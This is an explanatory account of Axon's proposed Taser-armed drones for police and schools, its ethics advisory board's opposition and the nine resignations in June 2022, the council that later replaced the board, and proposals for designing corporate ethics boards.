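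The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, ranging in size from a few officers to thousands. The Stanford Center for Racial Justice describes a surprising lack of uniformity in their Taser policies. Even if Axon vetted an agency, it could not vet everyone the agency might hire. Friedman and colleagues cite a study of Florida that found just under 1,100 officers previously fired by an agency working in law enforcement in any given year.

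Some members objected more broadly that spending on expensive weapons could crowd out alternatives, such as sending someone other than the police to help a person in a mental health crisis. Others saw little reason to sell ION abroad. In the latest year of data, police had killed eleven people in Germany and three in England and Wales.

The majority's evidence about weak enforcement is solid, although one study that Friedman and colleagues cite found that Taser abuse was apparently rare. But this evidence is a stronger argument against selling ION widely than against a pilot. Axon could have chosen a few well-run agencies, helped to train their officers, and shut the product off if they misused it. The majority replied that a successful pilot could lead to sales to many other agencies, which was a reasonable fear given how widely Axon had marketed its license plate reader.

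Members also disagreed about how other companies would react. A carefully designed ION might have set an example for other vendors, as the board had hoped Axon's plate readers would. But that argument was much weaker for ION, because plate readers were already on the market, whereas Axon might be the first to sell police a product like ION. Competitors could then offer cheaper versions without the safeguards, and pressure from them might eventually lead Axon to weaken its own. Governments with poor human rights records could also copy the design.

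The majority's case had a more basic difficulty, which is that officers who might misuse ION already carry guns. If police used the drone only when they would otherwise have shot someone, even a badly run agency would probably do less harm with it than with guns. The majority's position makes more sense if police would also use ION when they would never have fired a gun. The early results from Chicago and the London trial made that a realistic concern.

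The board's design for the pilot required Axon to collect data on how often police used force. But a pilot in a few cities would probably have involved too few police shootings to show whether ION reduced them, since eleven years of records from Chicago had not settled that question for ordinary Tasers. The pilot could more easily have shown how often police used the drone and whether they followed the rules, which were the majority's main worries.

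## The school drone announcement, the resignations and what followed

The board had not yet explained its vote to Axon when the company announced a much bigger plan for armed drones. On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas, and police took more than an hour to confront him. On 31 May an Axon employee emailed Friedman, the board's chair, to say that the company was going ahead with Taser drones and would present them as an answer to school shootings. Members had about 48 hours to respond, Protocol reported.

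Board members urged Smith not to go public. When that failed, they agreed unanimously on a statement calling the decision "deeply regrettable", according to Associated Press reports in Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. Axon tweeted the statement shortly after its own announcement on Thursday 2 June.

### The plan for schools

Axon (2022) announced that it had "formally begun development" of a remotely operated Taser drone that could incapacitate a gunman in less than 60 seconds. As part of a larger plan, schools and businesses would share their security camera feeds with police through Fusus, then a partner of Axon, and camera owners would decide when to share. Axon would also expand its virtual reality training for police. Another partner, DroneSense, would work on remote piloting, while Axon wrote software to help operators aim. A person would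 make every decision to fire. Axon expected a working proof of concept in 2023 and a full system in 2024.

In a concept video, the drones sat in school ceilings inside housings that resembled smoke detectors. According to *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings* (Barrett, 2022), a teacher would press a panic button and a trained pilot elsewhere would take over. Smith gave more details when he took public questions on Reddit on Friday 3 June. Each drone might carry up to four Taser darts and a loudspeaker, and the pilot could ram it into the gunman if the darts failed. Drones could wait in hallways and enter rooms through special vents, and would cost each school about $1,000 a year. Smith acknowledged that the idea "can sound nuts".

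Axon had been exploring Taser drones for police since at least 2016, according to the Reuters report *Axon halts Taser drone work* (Dastin and Dave, 2022). Smith's 2019 book, *The End of Killing*, includes a fictional shooting at a daycare centre. In The Markup's summary of the scene, software that constantly listens for gunfire locates the source of a shot, and a small drone drops into the room within a second. The drone's camera looks for muzzle flashes, and police fire the Taser remotely, all within two seconds of the first shot. The real technology was much less advanced. Over the previous year, Axon had produced computer renderings and run an internal test of whether a flying drone could fire Taser darts.

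Smith argued that the only workable response to a mass shooter was another person with a gun, and that this had to change. He compared the drones to fire sprinklers. In 2020 about 3,500 Americans died in fires and 45,222 died of gunshot injuries, yet only fire protection was built into every modern building. The gunshot figure includes suicides and shootings in private homes, so it greatly overstates how many deaths equipment in schools could prevent. Smith also thought drones were a better idea than arming teachers, which others had proposed after Uvalde.

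Smith explained the timing to the Associated Press. If he waited six months, he said, people would forget the pain of the shooting and "focus a lot more on what could go wrong", which Axon had set up the board to consider.

### Objections to the plan

Many of the objections were practical. Mass shooters often wear body armor, which can make a Taser useless. They also go into rooms and close the door, as the Uvalde gunman did. "Drones can't fly through closed doors," Friedman told the Associated Press, adding that the idea would work only with a drone in every classroom in the country. According to Friedman and colleagues, Axon later suggested cutting openings in all the doors. Mecole Jordan-McBride, whom Axon had appointed in 2019 under the name Mecole Jordan, pointed out that nobody could know in advance which school a gunman would attack, so every school would need the system.

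Smith thought a drone might distract a gunman even without a Taser, and that it would be a "good thing" if the gunman shot at the drone instead of at people. This is plausible, even if the gunman wore body armor, but it is an argument for an unarmed drone, which would have raised far fewer ethical problems.

The cameras worried members as much as the weapon. A remote pilot would have to find the gunman, so the school would need cameras throughout the building. The board had warned Axon for years against real-time, persistent surveillance. Friedman and colleagues cite research finding that surveillance does not necessarily make schools safer and that schools often use it to punish minor misconduct. Black students are four times more likely than others to attend a heavily monitored school. Axon promised that owners would control their cameras, which limited what police could see but did not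 stop a school from using the footage against its own students.

Former members also objected that the plan did nothing about access to guns, and that someone kept out of a classroom could attack a playground, a church or a supermarket instead. These are weaker arguments against the drones themselves, since sprinklers are worth having even though they do not prevent arson. They are stronger if drones would distract politicians from gun laws, as the members thought they would.

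The plan also conflicted with the safeguards the board had designed for a police pilot, which required officers to be at the scene and a supervisor to unlock the Taser. The school drone was supposed to act before officers arrived, and a supervisor would have had only seconds to check anything. In its announcement, Axon promised verified operators, video and complete records, but these commitments came mostly from its own earlier principles.

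In one respect, the drone was easier to justify in schools than in the pilot. Almost nobody doubts that police may use force against someone who is shooting children, so there was less reason to fear that they would use the drone when they would otherwise have held back, rather than in place of their guns. But this applies only during a shooting, and once a school had armed drones in its ceilings, someone might want to use them to break up a fight.

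### Whether two days' notice was enough

The members who resigned accused Axon of bypassing its commitment to consult them. In Axon's partial defence, it did tell the board before the public announcement. Friedman and colleagues also acknowledge that the board had briefly discussed responding to school shootings as a possible use of ION.

But the board had never evaluated that use or proposed safeguards for it, and members learned from the email of a decision Axon had already made. Axon made the plan public and, in the same announcement, asked the board to "re-engage" and consider giving further guidance. That was too late for the discussion of pros and cons promised in the operating principles.

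Smith later played down the announcement. In a statement quoted in Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022), he called the school drone "an idea, not a product" and said the delivery date had only indicated what was possible. That is hard to reconcile with the announcement, which said that formal development had begun and that a full system would be ready in two years.

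### The pause and the resignations

By Friday 3 June, Ryan Calo, a board member and law professor at the University of Washington, had told the Associated Press that he would not be surprised by resignations. Smith said he hoped members would stay, and that the public dispute at least proved "our board is not a whitewash".

On Sunday 5 June Smith announced that Axon was pausing the project. Axon already knew that the nine members were leaving, although they did not publish their resignation statement until Monday. Dastin and Dave reported that Abd-Almageed had told Reuters of the nine resignations before Smith's statement, and in the statement Smith called it "unfortunate that some members of Axon's ethics advisory panel have chosen to withdraw".

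The resignations may not have caused the pause. Smith attributed it to "feedback", and there had been plenty from outside the board. EFF (2022), for example, had encouraged critics to ask Smith hard questions on Reddit. But the board's private pleas and public dissent had not changed Axon's plans, and the company paused the project within three days of the drone announcement, once most of the board was leaving.

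The nine who resigned were Friedman, Abd-Almageed, Calo, Jordan-McBride, Miles Brundage, Danielle Citron, Rebekah Delsol, Chris Harris and Jennifer Lynch. In their statement, which the Policing Project published, they wrote that the drones had no realistic chance of solving the problem of mass shootings and that the surveillance would harm communities that were already overpoliced. Many of them also thought Axon was "trading on the tragedy" of Uvalde and of a recent shooting in Buffalo, New York. Axon's shares had risen nearly 6 percent on the announcement. Smith told a Reddit user that the company was "absolutely not" using the shootings to attract investors.

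Axon had rejected the board's advice before, and Friedman told the Associated Press that this was acceptable as long as it followed "thoughtful discussion and coordination", so being overruled was not in itself their reason for leaving. Jordan-McBride's resignation is the best evidence that the process mattered. She had voted for the police pilot, according to The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid’s school*, but found the school plan "fanciful" and not completely thought through.

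Smith complained that the members had left before Axon "heard or had a chance to address their technical questions". Friedman similarly complained that Axon had gone public before the board could explain why it had voted against the pilot. Smith conceded that his company's passion for stopping mass shootings had "led us to move quickly".

### The members who stayed

Sources disagree about how many members did not resign. Friedman and colleagues describe a board of twelve, which leaves three after the nine resignations. But the Policing Project's press release announcing the resignations, *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022), describes a board of 13, which leaves four. WIRED reported that four members had not signed, including the former police leaders Carmen Best, Charlie Beck and Warren Stanley. The fourth was probably Giles Herdale,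 who had joined in early 2021 and later served on the council that replaced the board. A board of 13 would fit the vote of eight to four if one member did not take part.

Smith had said that the former police chiefs supported the pilot. If he meant Best, Beck and Stanley, they and Jordan-McBride cast all four votes in favour, and everyone who voted against the pilot resigned. The members who stayed do not appear to have publicly explained why. However, they had apparently joined the unanimous statement against Axon's June announcement, so supporting a police pilot did not mean supporting the announcement. The board disbanded shortly afterwards.

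### Axon's armed drones after 2022

Smith remained interested in armed drones after the pause. In October 2022 Axon set a goal of halving gun deaths between police and the public within ten years, and it came to treat the drones as one way to meet that goal. In January 2023 Smith announced partnerships with several drone companies at an Axon conference in Las Vegas. The company told The Record that Taser drones in schools were still only an idea and a long way off, but Smith was discussing them with teachers and school boards. The nine former members released their report on Project ION the same month.

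Some shareholders wanted Axon to drop the idea altogether. Open MIC, a group that presses companies through shareholder proposals, called on it to abandon the school plan. A foundation, in a proposal that Axon printed in its annual report, called the announcement "a tremendous failure of management's self-governance procedures". Axon replied that armed drones could save lives.

In July 2023, Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. Sky-Hero had already fitted some of its machines with a device that distracts people with a noise as loud as a semiautomatic rifle. By September, Axon was talking less about schools. A spokesperson told The Markup that interest in Taser drones was highest "in areas of public safety" and that the company had none for sale.

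Axon gave its fullest later defence in *Force for Good*, a 2023 corporate responsibility report. It promised never to make a drone designed to kill, and argued that lethal drones already existed and that less lethal ones would make them harder to justify. The former members had feared that ION would instead make armed police drones normal and lead to deadlier ones. Few police forces have used armed drones of any kind, so there is little evidence for either view.

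As of November 2023, Axon had not shipped a Taser-equipped drone, but it maintained that someone should develop one and that no organization was better suited to do so. No such product appears to have reached the market by December 2026, and it is unclear how much work Axon is still doing on one. Of the companies in the 2022 plan, Fusus now belongs to Axon, and DroneSense is part of Versaterm, another police technology company.

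### The Ethics and Equity Advisory Council

Axon introduced the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council in September 2022. Axon's page *Our commitment to responsible innovation* lists 15 members, divided into American and British groups. They include two people who have been in prison, a retired nurse whose son died in a shooting, a civil rights lawyer and several youth and community workers. The council comes much closer than the board did to meeting the 2018 open letter's demand about heavily policed communities. But the list has no computer scientist or engineer, so it includes nobody who could question Axon's technical claims from experience, as Abd-Almageed could.

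The council reviews only "a limited number of early stage products per year", and it has helped Axon write a racial equity toolkit for product teams. The board did not review everything either, but Axon had promised to bring it any technology that carried substantial ethical risks. Axon makes no such promise to the council on its page. Axon did not directly answer when The Markup asked whether the council was advising the company on armed drones.

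Axon describes the council as independent, but according to The Markup, one of Axon's executive vice presidents leads it. Friedman chaired the board, and the Policing Project staffed it. With this outside staff, the board published its operating principles and its reasons for major recommendations. In September 2023, The Markup found no reports or operating principles from the council on Axon's website. Axon later posted a year-end report on the council's work in 2023.

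The Markup also found that Axon appeared to have removed the old board's reports from its site. They are still available because the Policing Project kept its own copies.

The council seems to have lasted until at least December 2025, when Smith mentioned its advice in his post about face recognition. Whether it still meets is unclear.

### Proposals for designing ethics boards

The consultancy Gartner used Axon's board as a model for other companies. Gartner's *How to Prevent AI Dangers With Ethical AI* advises companies to be "totally transparent" with a board about every AI project and to have senior leaders respond publicly to its recommendations. Transparency would have helped if it had meant telling members about the school plan when Smith first considered announcing it. A public response alone would have changed little, because Axon's announcement acknowledged that most of the board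 had voted against the police drone. Requiring Axon to respond before it acted would have mattered more. The board planned to publish its report on ION in the fall of 2022, and if Axon had been obliged to answer that report first, it could not have made the announcement in June.

Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier took a broader approach in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), setting out five choices for a company: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether its decisions are binding, and its resources. Better members or more resources would probably not have helped here, since the board had expertise and staff but only two days. A separate legal structure might have let the board survive the break with Axon, but would not have delayed the announcement.

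Binding board decisions could have made the biggest difference. If the May vote had been binding, Axon could not have run the police pilot. But the company might still have argued that a drone for schools was a different product, so the board would also have needed authority over new uses of a technology it had rejected and over whether Axon could announce them.

Two people involved with the board doubted that companies should be left to solve the problem themselves. Max Isaacs, a Policing Project lawyer who had assisted the board, told The Markup that relying on vendors to set up such boards was "a very problematic concept", and asked whether anyone had independently tested the benefits they claimed. Calo wanted law as a "backstop". A law requiring independent testing before sale would not have stopped Smith from announcing the school drone, which did not yet exist in working form, but schools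 could not have bought it until someone had shown that it worked.
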